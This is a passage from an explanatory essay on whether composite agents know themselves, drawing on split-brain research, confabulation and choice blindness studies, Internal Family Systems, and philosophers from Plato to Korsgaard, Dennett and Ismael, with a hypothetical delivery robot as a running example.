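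The Blums call this model distributed because no single processor builds it. But every sketch is a broadcast chunk, and every processor stores every broadcast, so all the processors share the same self-model, including its errors. The Blums suggest that if the sketch of a working leg got the label NOT-SELF, the machine might beg for an amputation, as some people with body integrity dysphoria do.

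The machine's sketch of itself may contain a sketch of that sketch, but the Blums point out that each is less detailed than the one before, so the series soon ends in an empty sketch.

The movement test shows what the machine controls, but not how. The delivery robot could learn from it that the wheels were its own, but not that the battery module could cap their current. During the stop in the corridor, the test would even have suggested that the wheels were not the robot's own, since they did not respond to commands.

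The Blums also claim that their machine would have subjective experience. They derive this from axioms under which certain broadcasts evoke an experience, so anyone who doubts the axioms need not accept the conclusion. The machine can store, query and correct information about itself whether or not the axioms are true.

### Internal Family Systems

Internal Family Systems is a form of psychotherapy built around unblending. *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems in the treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder* (Ally, Tobiasz Veltz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the therapy treats the mind as a collection of "parts", patterns that show up in thoughts, emotions, sensations and behaviour. It distinguishes these parts from a "Self", a core consciousness with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and confidence.

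Treatment starts with a passing thought, feeling or bodily sensation. The patient explores it and notices their own attitude towards it. If the attitude is hostile, for example, the therapist takes this as a sign that the observer is another part, and the patient turns to that part next. This continues until the patient feels compassion, which the therapist takes as a sign of the Self. The patient then revisits traumatic memories in imagination.

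Minsky also uses the word "Self" with a capital letter, but his glossary defines it as the myth that each person contains a special part that embodies the essence of the mind. The homunculus objection is much stronger against a Self with compassion, curiosity and confidence than against the B-brain, because those are qualities of a whole person. A defender could reply that the Self is the condition of a mind in which no single part dominates, rather than an extra observer. This avoids the regress, but then it is no longer obvious why the Self should see the parts accurately.

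The clinical evidence is limited. Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues (2025), in *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention*, treated ten adults with both post-traumatic stress disorder and a substance use disorder, with no control group. The 2026 study enrolled 30 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder in a 16-week online group programme. Their symptoms fell by about 0.63 standard deviations, but this study also lacked a control group, and the researchers caution that they can't attribute the change to the therapy.

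*A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment* (Joss, Comeau and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test. A copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah lists 82 participants and a comparison group that received nature-based stress reduction, to control for the attention patients get in any treatment. Joss and colleagues draw the modest conclusion that the programme is feasible and acceptable to patients.

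Even a large benefit over the comparison group would not show that parts exist. Patients might improve because they learned to see a thought as a thought, whether or not a part had produced it. Ally and colleagues also cite a trial that compared cognitive behavioural therapy with compassion-focused therapy. It found large benefits from both and no significant difference between them, although a follow-up a year later found lasting benefits from the compassion-focused therapy for people with childhood trauma. Because the two therapies have different theories of the mind, their success can't establish either theory.

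Patients' reports about their parts are also weak evidence, because patients learn the vocabulary from their therapists. Sotala finds the therapy's model useful, but writes in *Sequence introduction* that it put him off for a long time because it sounded fake. He tries to rebuild it from mechanisms already demonstrated in machine learning. This can show that a mind could work this way, but not that human minds do.

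### Who holds the self-model, and who checks it?

In Minsky's B-brain, one part has a model of another, and nothing checks that model unless there is a C-brain. The models in his collection of self-models could correct one another, but a person uses them in different situations, so contradictions can go unnoticed. Minsky gives the example of a fortune-teller who amazes a stranger by saying that the stranger is sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. He suggests this works because almost any statement about a person agrees with at least some of that person's self-models. He thinks people's models of their friends are often better than their models of themselves, so the most useful check may come from other people.

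In Internal Family Systems, the Self observes the parts, and the therapist judges from the patient's attitude whether the Self is really the one observing. This judgment tests the observer's mood more than its accuracy. A calm and compassionate patient can still be wrong about why a part formed, and the therapist has little evidence besides the patient's account.

Sotala's summarizing subagent holds a model of what has passed through the workspace. Other subagents could rate its reliability, as they did with sensor 62, but they would need another record of past contents to check its summaries against. Every processor in the Blums' machine has such a record, so any of them could catch a false summary. The machine also learns from its errors. For example, after the right name turns up, the processor that had suggested the letter S gives its own information less weight.

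This combination is the strongest check any of these theories provides, but it covers only the messages that reached the workspace and the predictions that later events could test. Suppose the delivery robot used this combination, but its arm had sent the battery module a warning of the surge over a direct link. All the modules would have identical records that included the code "low" but not the surge, so a summary that blamed the battery would match every record.

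## When the reporting part invents an explanation: evidence from people

The delivery robot gave its battery as the explanation because the module that ran the loudspeaker had no report of the slipped parcel. Some people with severe epilepsy are in a similar position because surgeons have cut the main connection between the half of the brain that produces their speech and the other half. An experimenter can therefore give the other half a reason for acting that never reaches the speaking half, and then ask the person why they acted.

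### How to question half a brain

The corpus callosum is a band of roughly 200 million nerve fibres that joins the brain's left and right hemispheres. Surgeons cut it, in an operation called a callosotomy, to stop seizures from spreading across the brain. Smaller connections between the hemispheres usually survive, and both hemispheres still share a brain stem, which, according to Scientific American's *Spheres of Influence*, gives them much of the same information about the body's position.

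*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) reports that patients mostly behave normally in company and say they feel no different after the operation. Because they move their eyes and heads, both hemispheres see most of what is around them. To test one hemisphere at a time, experimenters rely on the way nerves cross over. Each hemisphere receives what a person sees on the opposite side of the point they are looking at, and controls the fingers of the opposite hand. In most people, only the left hemisphere can produce speech.

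In Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga recalls that when experimenters flashed a picture on a patient's left, the patient reported seeing nothing but could easily point to a matching object. The psychologist Michael Miller gives a similar example for touch in Fernandez's *New findings in split-brain science* (2025). A patient with closed eyes and a comb in the left hand can't say what it is, but will run it through their hair if asked to use it.

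Apparent communication between the hemispheres can mislead experimenters. Gazzaniga and a colleague once flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow. But when they flashed "sky" and "scraper", he drew a sky above a comb-like scraper rather than a skyscraper. Each hemisphere had drawn its own word, so the words were combined only on the paper. A single hemisphere could combine words, because a patient whose right hemisphere received both "fire" and "arm" drew a rifle.

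### The chicken claw and the snow shovel

In the late 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowstorm to the right. The patient then pointed to a related picture with each hand, a chicken with the right and a shovel with the left. When the experimenters asked why the left hand was pointing to the shovel, the patient promptly answered that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

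The patient's answer is a confabulation, a sincere but invented explanation. Usually nobody can be sure that a person's stated reason is wrong, but here the experimenters had supplied the real one. The patient's left hemisphere had information about the claw, the chicken and the pointing hand but not the snow, and the answer fits those three and leaves the snow out.

Gazzaniga inferred that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a process that looks for an explanation of events, including the person's own actions, and supplies one even when it lacks the relevant facts. In Scientific American he links this process to a guessing game in which a light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time, in random order. People look for a pattern and are right only 68% of the time. Someone who guessed "top" on a random 80% of turns would get the same score, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.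 The right hemisphere of split-brain patients always guesses "top", which scores 80%.

The shovel case shows that a person can explain an action fluently without any access to its cause, but it is much weaker evidence for a special interpreter. Someone using an ordinary ability to explain events would give the same answer from the same incomplete facts, and that answer may have little to do with a tendency to look for patterns in lights. Patients also don't always produce an explanation. De Haan and colleagues describe a patient called Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left. His comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it.

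Similar mistakes have turned up in a new group of patients in Germany. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman, TJ, who insisted that she felt nothing when an object was put in her left hand. In another test, though, she could use that hand to show exactly where it had been touched. Later, when she tried to copy patterns with coloured blocks, her right hand couldn't even arrange the blocks in a square, and she said that something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then quickly built most of the patterns. Bekir and colleagues call this episode anecdotal, but it resembles the robot's mistake. Poor eyesight is a reasonable guess for a speaker who can't tell that the other hemisphere has the skill.

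### One mind or two?

The early experiments suggested that the operation leaves two conscious agents in one head, only one of which can talk. In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) challenged this with extensive tests of two patients with a completely severed corpus callosum. As in earlier studies, the patients couldn't tell whether an object on the left matched one on the right. But they could report an object's presence anywhere in view, and identify and locate it better than chance, whether they answered in speech or with either hand. This held even when they were highly confident, which Pinto and colleagues took as a sign of conscious perception.

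The resulting theory, set out in *Conscious unity, split perception* (2017), is that one agent sees everything and controls the whole body, but the information from the left and right never comes together. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film whose sound is out of sync with the picture.

Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) reply in *Unifying control over the body* that two agents could produce the same behaviour. Each hemisphere may have some control over the arm on its own side, and surviving connections deep in the brain could carry rough information about where an object is. The hemispheres could also use cross-cueing, in which one causes a small movement, perhaps of the eyes or face, that the other can detect. A patient, LB, could name any number from 2 to 9 flashed on his left, but he took longer for larger numbers. He explained that he counted silently until one number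 "stood out".

Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, doubt that cross-cueing explains the 2017 results, because a cue probably carries no more than one bit and most of the tasks needed more. LB's method weakens this argument. If both hemispheres are following the same count, a single "stop" signal picks out one number from eight, because its timing carries the rest of the information. It is unclear whether LB's signal travelled through muscles or inside the brain.

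The two camps even describe the 2017 data differently. Volz and colleagues say the patient could report an object's location across hemispheres but not its identity, whereas the original paper reports better-than-chance recognition of both. Miller's team has since given some of the German patients a computerised version of the task while tracking their eyes. According to an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), the team found no sign of unified control.

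Members of both camps wrote the 2020 review with de Haan and agreed that the evidence could not settle whether there are one or two conscious agents. They suggested asking a patient to choose freely among four options, each paired with a different activity, and to imagine the activity for the chosen option. A brain scan could then reveal each hemisphere's choice separately. If the hemispheres chose independently and were equally likely to pick each option, their choices would match only a quarter of the time.

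A patient may also be unaware that information is missing. Pinto, Villa and colleagues briefly showed a patient called DDC two shapes and asked whether they were the same and how sure he was. He did better than chance when both shapes were on one side, and was highly confident 21% of the time. With one on each side, he did no better than chance but was highly confident 52% of the time. He also remarked that these trials were easier. The researchers think he assumed his view of the world was unified as usual, but they can't rule out that the operation damaged his insight into his own abilities.

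In their second experiment, DDC saw a square or a circle, then either an "X" or a question mark. He had to answer "X" to an "X" and name the earlier shape after a question mark. On question-mark trials he was right 68.7% of the time when the two symbols were on opposite sides and 58.7% when they were on the same side. Pinto and colleagues conclude that he could combine the information if he did so deliberately. That seems too strong, because there were at most 48 trials of each kind, and anyone who recognized the question mark could get half of them right by guessing between a square and a circle.

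In *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* (2018), the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argues that perception, thought and the control of action are divided deeply enough between a split-brain patient's hemispheres to make each a thinker and an agent. But she also argues that self-consciousness makes the patient one person with two minds. In a post about the book, she points out that the thinker that speaks says "I" about anything either thinker does. A patient may say "I didn't mean to do that" or "I must have done it unconsciously", but never that someone else did it.

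If Schechter is right, the patient resembles Roelofs's imagined group, whose members think only in terms of "we". The speaker's self-model covers the whole person but does not mark the boundary between the two thinkers. Critics can reply that the speaker says "I" because there is only one thinker. The pronoun fits both views, so it doesn't help decide between them.

### How much connection is enough

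One of the German patients, BT, still has about a centimetre of fibres in the splenium, the back part of the corpus callosum. His surgeon had planned to cut the whole corpus callosum but stopped because a nearby artery was becoming congested. Bekir and colleagues expected the remaining fibres to carry visual information but little else. They compared BT with three patients whose corpus callosum was completely cut. The table shows how many answers each patient got right.

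| Task | Hemispheres involved | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers the examiner is holding up | Left only | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | not tested |
| | Both | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | not tested |
| Show where the examiner touched a hand | One at a time | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| | Both | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
| Name an object by touch | Left only | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
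| | Both | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |

BT did almost perfectly on everything, including touch. The other three generally did well when a task needed only one hemisphere and badly when it needed both. Some tests had too few trials to show much. For example, NR named three of five objects in his left hand, which Bekir and colleagues count as chance performance because the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

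Brain scans show a similar pattern. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, measured how closely activity in different brain areas rose and fell together while patients rested. The study compared six patients with 100 healthy adults, according to Petrova (2025) in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*. Synchronization between the hemispheres was much lower than normal in the four patients with complete cuts, but close to normal in BT, who kept about 10% of his corpus callosum, and in another patient who kept 62%.

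Synchronized activity doesn't prove that two areas are communicating. Santander and colleagues report in *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain* (2026) that watching a film increased synchrony between the hemispheres of split-brain patients, presumably because both received the same sights and sounds. The result for BT is more convincing because his answers in the behavioural tests also required information to cross between his hemispheres.

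The remaining fibres may not have been enough from the start. Bekir and colleagues first tested BT 70 months after surgery, but tested the others after 6 to 34 months, so his brain had much longer to reorganize. Time alone probably isn't enough, because patients with complete cuts still fail to compare objects across their field of view many years later. But BT may have needed both the fibres and the time. Some earlier patients with a similar remnant had trouble passing information between the hemispheres, and experimenters tested several of them within a year of surgery.

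BT's remnant is also small only compared with a whole corpus callosum. If the callosum's 200 million fibres are evenly spread, the remaining 10% contains 20 million, hundreds of times as many as connect an octopus's brain to its arms. The tests needed very little information to cross between the hemispheres. Reporting how many fingers someone is holding up, from one to five, takes less than three bits. BT's results show that a partial connection can be enough for simple reports, but not how much his speaking hemisphere can learn about why the other one made a choice.

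### Reasons people give when their brains are intact

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that healthy people often explain themselves in much the same way as the brain surgery patient in the shovel story. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked directly.

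In another experiment, people memorized word pairs and then answered apparently unrelated questions. For example, some memorized "ocean–moon", which hints at the brand Tide, and later had to name a detergent. Such pairs doubled the frequency of the answers they hinted at, from 10% to 20%. People who said "Tide" tended to explain that it was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people infer why they acted from common beliefs about what usually causes what. If so, an outsider with the same beliefs should give the same answer. To test this, they had students read about a job applicant and rate her. They varied details such as her looks and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The students' accounts of what had influenced their ratings closely matched the guesses of outsiders who had rated nobody. For most of the ratings, neither the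 accounts nor the guesses matched what had actually influenced the students. The students were accurate about what had influenced their ratings of her intelligence, but so were the outsiders. On this evidence, the students had no privileged access to the causes of their judgments.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that a person knows what they are attending to, feeling or planning in a way that others don't. Their claim was about causes, and some of their evidence for it is open to challenge. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the experimenters could detect an influence only by comparing groups, while each participant saw just one version of the task. Ben Newell and David Shanks add in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014) that shoppers may not have been responding to position. If shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred the latest pair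 unless it seemed worse, those who denied choosing by position were correct.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, participants then held the photograph they had chosen and explained their choice. Three times, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Counting everyone who later showed any suspicion raised the figure to no more than 26%. One man explained a swapped photograph by saying that he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

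The researchers named this effect choice blindness. They also compared the explanations people gave after swaps with those they gave for their real choices, and found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. A listener therefore couldn't have used any of these qualities to tell which explanations were for choices the person hadn't made. Similarly, a fluent account that an agent gives in a single voice doesn't show that the agent had access to the causes of its action, because speakers without access can sound the same. It doesn't rule out access either, since people may have known their reasons on the ordinary trials and improvised only after a swap.

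The effect extends beyond faces. In a 2010 supermarket study, Hall and colleagues asked shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched them. Shoppers noticed fewer than a third of the switches. In a 2012 study, they had 160 people rate statements on moral questions, then reversed the meaning of two of the statements. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many went on to argue for the view they had originally rejected.

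Trust in the experimenter, weak preferences and forgetfulness may all contribute. Someone who has forgotten which face they chose may still have some access to why they chose it. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the photograph experiment but had an interviewer help some participants recall in detail how they had made their choice. These participants detected 80% of the swaps. The interview may only have improved their memory of the face, but the result suggests that people often have more information about a choice than they use when asked to explain it.

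### Do people know their own attitudes by interpretation?

The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further than Nisbett and Wilson. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people have to interpret themselves to learn what they judge, intend or have decided, as well as why. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a single faculty for working out what someone thinks. It evolved for understanding others, and people also use it on themselves.
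2. The faculty's information about the person's own mind comes from what the mind broadcasts to all its parts, as in global workspace theory.
3. The mind broadcasts only contents with a sensory form, such as sights, sounds, bodily feelings, mental images and inner speech. Judgments, decisions and intentions have no such form.
4. The faculty therefore can't detect a person's judgments, decisions and intentions directly. It has to infer them from the broadcast contents and from what the person does and the situation they are in.

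Suppose a woman hears herself think, "I'll phone him tomorrow." According to Carruthers, this sentence is evidence of her decision, not the decision itself, and she interprets it much as she would if a friend said it aloud. She is usually right, because she has far more evidence about herself than about her friend. She also interprets it so quickly that she doesn't notice herself doing it, and she thinks she knows her decision directly.

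Carruthers thinks this explains confabulation well. If people always interpret themselves, they should make mistakes when the evidence is misleading, and the mistakes should feel like ordinary self-knowledge. But the same mistakes also fit a theory in which people interpret themselves only some of the time. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich propose in *Mindreading* (2003) that the mind has a simple monitor that takes a belief such as "it is raining" and produces the belief "I believe that it is raining". People would then use the monitor to know what they believe, and interpretation to explain why they believe it.

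The two theories make different predictions about people who have difficulty understanding others. If Carruthers is right, such people should have similar difficulty understanding their own attitudes, while under Nichols and Stich's theory the monitor could still work. Both sides cite studies of autism but disagree about what the studies show.

Other critics reject the third step. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gave people beepers that sounded at random moments and asked what was in their minds just before the beep. Some reported a definite thought with no words or images. If they were right, thoughts can become available without a sensory form. Carruthers can answer that these reports are also quick interpretations, but then it is hard to see what report could count against him.

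A different reply is that people often don't need to examine their own minds to know what they believe. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that someone who is asked whether they think there will be a third world war considers the world, not their own mind. If they conclude that there will be one, they can say that they believe it. This method isn't available to an outsider, and it doesn't require a monitor or any interpretation of their own behaviour. It works less well for old beliefs, since thinking about the question again may change the answer.

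Even if Nichols and Stich or Evans are right, a person can have access to a belief without having access to its cause. A perfect monitor in the split-brain patient's left hemisphere could have reported the belief that the shovel was for the chicken shed, but not the snow scene that led the patient to choose it.

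## Whether acting as one agent needs a unified self-model

The split-brain patient who pointed to a shovel gave the wrong reason for it, but he went on behaving as one person. People with intact brains also sometimes explain choices they never made, and they too behave as one person. This suggests that an agent can act as one even with a poor model of itself. Philosophers have usually started with the opposite case, people who know quite well what they are doing and still work against themselves, and concluded that the mind must have parts.

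### Plato's thirsty man

Plato, in *Republic*, has Socrates argue from the case of a man who is thirsty but refuses to drink:

1. The same thing can't do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing.
2. Wanting to drink and refusing to drink are opposites.
3. Some people are thirsty and refuse to drink at the same time.
4. Therefore the thirst and the refusal belong to different parts of the soul.

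*Plato's Tripartite Theory of Motivation* (2010) points out that Socrates attributes the man's refusal to reasoning but doesn't say exactly why the man refuses. Presumably the man has worked out that the drink would be bad for him.

Plato defends the first premise against apparent exceptions. A man who stands still and waves his hands is not both still and moving, because one part of him is still and another part moves. A spinning top is a harder case, since the whole top seems to be both. Plato answers that the top is still with respect to its axis and moving with respect to its circumference.

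The example of the spinning top suggests a way to avoid the conclusion that the soul has parts. Perhaps one undivided soul wants the water in one respect, because it would relieve a dry throat, and rejects it in another, because it would make him ill. Plato insists that thirst in itself is a desire for drink, not for good drink, so it includes no judgement about what is good. The thirst and the judgement are therefore different states, but they need not belong to different parts of the soul, just as a single shopper can like a coat and dislike its price.

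The argument could also produce too many parts. A man who wants salty bread because he is hungry, and refuses it because he is thirsty, would need two parts for his appetites alone. Plato stops at three: reason, appetite and "spirit", the source of anger. He separates spirit from appetite with the story of Leontius, who noticed some corpses at a place of execution and felt both a desire to look and disgust. Leontius covered his head for a while, then ran up to the bodies and told his eyes to take their fill.

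Leontius knew about both his desire and his disgust, and he still gave in to the desire. If people like him exist, a good self-model is not enough for unity of agency.

### Davidson's partition

The philosopher Donald Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, observes that there are reasons for and against every action, and that people normally weigh them and decide. Conflict between desires becomes puzzling when a person weighs the reasons, judges one action to be best, and then intentionally does another.

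Davidson borrows an example from Freud. A man in a park picks up a branch that might trip someone and throws it into a hedge. On the tram home he realizes the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, walks back and returns it to the path. Davidson adds that the man had judged that going back was not worth the time and trouble, and that he accepts the principle that he should do what he judges best, all things considered.

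The man's desire to move the branch plays two roles. First he weighs it against the trouble of going back and judges that the trouble matters more. Then the desire makes him ignore his principle of acting on his best judgement. In the second role the desire is a cause but not a reason, because wanting to move a branch is no argument against that principle.

This kind of causation is common between two people. Suppose a man wants his neighbour to come into his garden, so he grows a beautiful flower there. She sees it and comes in for a closer look. His wish caused her to come, but it was not her reason for coming, and she may not have known about it. Davidson concludes that a single mind must also contain semi-independent structures, where something in one can cause something in another without being a reason for it.

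The partition may describe irrationality better than it explains it. Davidson says that the boundary lies wherever reasons break down, so it can't independently explain why they break down there. He also allows that a mental cause can fail to be a reason without any irrationality, as when someone recalls a name by humming a tune or sets out to change a habit they dislike. If humming a tune doesn't require a divided mind, it is not obvious that going back for the branch does. Davidson claims only that the partition leaves room for further explanations, such as how the division arose.

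### What the boundary hides

Davidson's boundary does not separate the conscious from the unconscious. The man in the park can know what he is doing, why he is doing it, and that it is not for the best.

Self-deception is more complicated. Davidson imagines Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and whose instructor is discouraging. Carlos knows the evidence points to a third failure, but the thought is painful, so he dwells on his charm and his acquaintance with the examiner until he believes he will pass. He has to remain aware of the evidence, because that awareness keeps motivating him to maintain the happier belief.

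In the extreme case, a person like Carlos believes that he will fail and also believes that he will pass. Davidson thinks this is possible, but he thinks nobody can believe the plain contradiction "I will fail and I will pass". The boundary therefore keeps the two beliefs from being combined, though both may be conscious. It also isolates the rule that one should believe what the total evidence supports. The two sides still share nearly everything else, including what Carlos knows about driving tests.

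Davidson adds that the agent can't survey the whole without erasing the boundary. This seems to conflict with the case of the man in the park, who sees his own irrationality clearly. The two claims are compatible if surveying the whole means using both beliefs together as premises. Carlos could perhaps say, "I'm fooling myself about this test", much as he might say that a friend was fooling himself, but he couldn't reason from both beliefs at once and keep them both.

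The delivery robot mistakenly set out for its charging bay because one module had the charge level and another had the distance. A better message between them would have prevented the mistake, but it would not help Carlos, who already has all the relevant facts. Composite agents can thus fail to know themselves either because their parts don't share information or because the agents don't use the information they have. Passing more information between the parts fixes only the first problem.

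Jean-Paul Sartre and Irving Thalberg both raised versions of an old objection to dividing the mind, which is that the parts turn into little people. If the parts have beliefs and desires, keep secrets and plot against one another, then the original person seems to vanish, and it is unclear who is responsible for what the person does. Davidson replies that a part is only a cluster of beliefs and desires that fit together better than the mind as a whole does. Clusters can overlap, and a cluster can have effects without anybody inside it deciding to produce them.

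This reply works because Davidson's theory requires so little of the parts. Carlos himself does the deceiving. If one part deceived another, the theory would need a deceiver who knows the truth and a victim who doesn't, and those do look like little people. But the reply also means that Davidson's argument gives little support to the idea of subagents with goals of their own.

### One body and one standpoint

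If a mind can divide like this, something must normally unify it. Korsgaard's *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) discusses this in a reply to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who had argued that a person is nothing more than a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events. Korsgaard grants, for the sake of argument, that no deeper fact makes someone one person, but argues that people still have practical grounds for regarding themselves as one.

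One reason a person has to act as one agent is that they have only one body. If the two halves of someone's brain disagree and send the limbs conflicting orders, neither half will get anything done until they agree. Korsgaard mentions a split-brain patient who tried to hug his wife with one arm and push her away with the other.

The other ground is the standpoint from which people deliberate. Someone choosing between two desires thinks of herself as something over and above them that makes the choice, rather than waiting to see which desire is stronger. She needs some principle for choosing, and by identifying with that principle she becomes a single agent. Korsgaard extends this over time, because careers and friendships take years and nobody can pursue them without identifying with their own future. In her view, people are each one person because they have one life to lead, rather than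 the other way around.

She uses the state as a comparison. By "nation" she means a group with a shared history and traditions. A nation becomes a state when its citizens adopt a way of settling conflicts and treat certain decisions as the decisions of all. This creates an agent without creating a new entity behind the citizens.

Having one body requires less unity than Korsgaard suggests. A person can walk and argue at the same time with little coordination, and an octopus can search with several arms at once. Only conflicts between incompatible actions need to be resolved, and a crude contest can resolve them. When the robot's battery module capped the current, the whole robot stopped, though its modules had not agreed on anything. Korsgaard's argument therefore depends mostly on the deliberative standpoint.

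That standpoint requires little self-knowledge. Korsgaard says that a person's conception of herself as a unified agent doesn't rest on "a unity of which you are conscious". Her example is an animal stalking its prey. In a practical sense it knows exactly what it is doing, though it is attending to the smell of the prey and the grass under its feet rather than to itself. So an animal can act as one agent without a model of its own mind.

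Deliberation requires more than stalking does, because the agent has to represent the motives it is choosing between, though it doesn't have to know where they came from. The shoppers who favoured the stockings on the right were probably wrong about what had influenced them, but each of them still chose one pair. A motive that never comes up in deliberation is more dangerous than one whose origin the agent gets wrong, because the agent can't weigh it and it may still cause the agent to act.

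The agent also has to be roughly right about what its parts will do when it decides. A sentry who resolves to stay awake all night doesn't need a correct theory of sleep, but he does need to be right that he can stay awake. Whether he can is a fact about him that deliberation doesn't change, and if he is wrong, his decision will fail. Lecture notes titled *Korsgaard's Kantian view of personal identity* (1999) raise a similar worry, that conclusions drawn from the practical standpoint seem to presuppose other conclusions.

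Garnett (2011), in *Practical reason and the unity of agency*, doubts two key steps in Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution*, which tries to connect the authority of the moral law to the idea of action. Korsgaard's earlier reply to Parfit is less ambitious and doesn't need that connection.

### A termite colony or a ship

Korsgaard writes that when people deliberate, it is *as if* something over and above their desires were choosing. Dennett and Ismael disagree about how much this "as if" implies.

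Dennett (1992), in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, compares a self to an object's centre of gravity. A centre of gravity has a location but no mass or colour. It is not a physical item, but physicists find it useful. Dennett's self is a similar abstraction, a point around which the stories about a person cohere. In *Artifactual selves* (Dennett, 2016), he denies that this makes the self an illusion and compares it to the Equator. He says that people posit a single central source of meaning and intention to make sense of their own and others' complicated activities.

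The self might be useful for prediction without controlling anything, just as a centre of gravity can help an engineer predict whether a bus will tip over without pushing the bus. Humphrey and Dennett illustrate this with a termite colony that builds mounds, gets to know its territory and sends out raiding parties, although each termite acts on its own, without a master plan. In *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, Sebo (2013) keeps the centre-of-gravity analogy but argues that Dennett has not made full use of it. Sebo ties the self to a person's psychology instead of their narrative, so that it can be both simple and useful in explanations.

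Ismael agrees that the brain contains no inner observer, but thinks the termite colony is the wrong comparison for at least some human behaviour. In a self-organizing system like the colony, each stream of information feeds directly into its own part of the behaviour. Her ship instead combines the information on a map and uses the map to steer. She reads Dennett as describing a mind that has such a map but uses it only for talk, while other subsystems steer.

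Ismael admits that Dennett doesn't always write this way, and that elsewhere he treats the machinery behind the inner monologue as a control centre. In her later essay *On Being Some-One*, she says that, when one looks at the details, not even Dennett denies that people form a collective standpoint that can influence what they do. She also concedes that people may really govern themselves less, and rationalize after the fact more, than they think. Ismael and Dennett therefore disagree partly about how much of human behaviour the self-model directs.

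Comparing what people say with what they do can't settle this. A ship steered by its map and a ship whose map is used only to write the log would both produce logs that usually match their course. Changing only the map would distinguish them. Suppose someone secretly moves the ship's marker ten miles north. If the ship is steered by the map, it will turn onto a course that would be right from the false position, at least until the next instrument reading corrects the marker. Otherwise, it will hold its course and only the log will change.

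The choice blindness experiments come close to doing this with people, because the experimenters changed what participants believed about their own choices. In a 2014 follow-up, Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people choose again between the same pairs of faces. Participants who had been led to believe they chose a face they had actually rejected became more likely to pick it the second time. This supports Ismael's view, since a change in the self-model changed later behaviour. It isn't conclusive, because looking at a face and thinking of reasons to like it might make it more attractive even if the self-model plays no part.

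Ismael argues that the map is useful because it makes behaviour flexible. A walker who learns that a bridge three miles ahead has closed will turn left at the next junction, even though the junction looks the same. She can do this because she represents where she is in relation to the bridge. Ants that follow a chemical trail have to wait for the trail to fade before they change course.

The ship's map doesn't show the crew. Ismael notes that the map could include the ship's inner workings if they broke down or needed regulating. Otherwise, the map is enough for steering the whole ship, even though it leaves out nearly everything about the parts. This fits the earlier account of what deliberation requires. To act as one, an agent needs to know where it stands and what it can do, but it needs a model of its parts only where they might fail. That is why the robot's arm and battery belonged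 on navigation's map.

### Self-models that help to make themselves true

Some statements about oneself make themselves true, whereas moving a ship's marker on a map doesn't move the ship. Ismael points out that a jury has not made up its mind until it gives its verdict, so "we find the defendant guilty" becomes true when the jury says it. She thinks the same of a person who judges or decides something in the first person. Such statements also bring obligations. Two jurors can disagree without either being at fault, but a jury that both convicts and acquits has made a mistake.

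A resolution is weaker than a verdict, because someone can sincerely resolve to stop drinking and then drink. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in books such as *Breakdown of Will* (2001), explains how predicting that one will keep a resolution can still help one keep it. He starts from evidence that people and animals discount delayed rewards along a curve that is steep at first and then flattens:

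V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, k is how strongly the person discounts, and V is what the reward is worth to them now.

Suppose a woman values an evening drink at 60 and a clear head the next day at 100, and discounts each by dividing its value by one plus the delay in days. Two days before the evening, the drink is worth 60/3 = 20 and the clear head 100/4 = 25, so she resolves not to drink. When the evening comes, the drink is worth 60 and the clear head 100/2 = 50, so she drinks. Ainslie describes such a person as a population of interests that are dominant at different times and have to bargain with one another, because none can simply bind the others.

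They can reach a settlement if she treats tonight as a test case. If she expects to do on the next three evenings whatever she does tonight, four drinks are worth 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 125 to her, and four clear heads are worth 50 + 33 + 25 + 20 = 128, so she stays sober even though her tastes have not changed.

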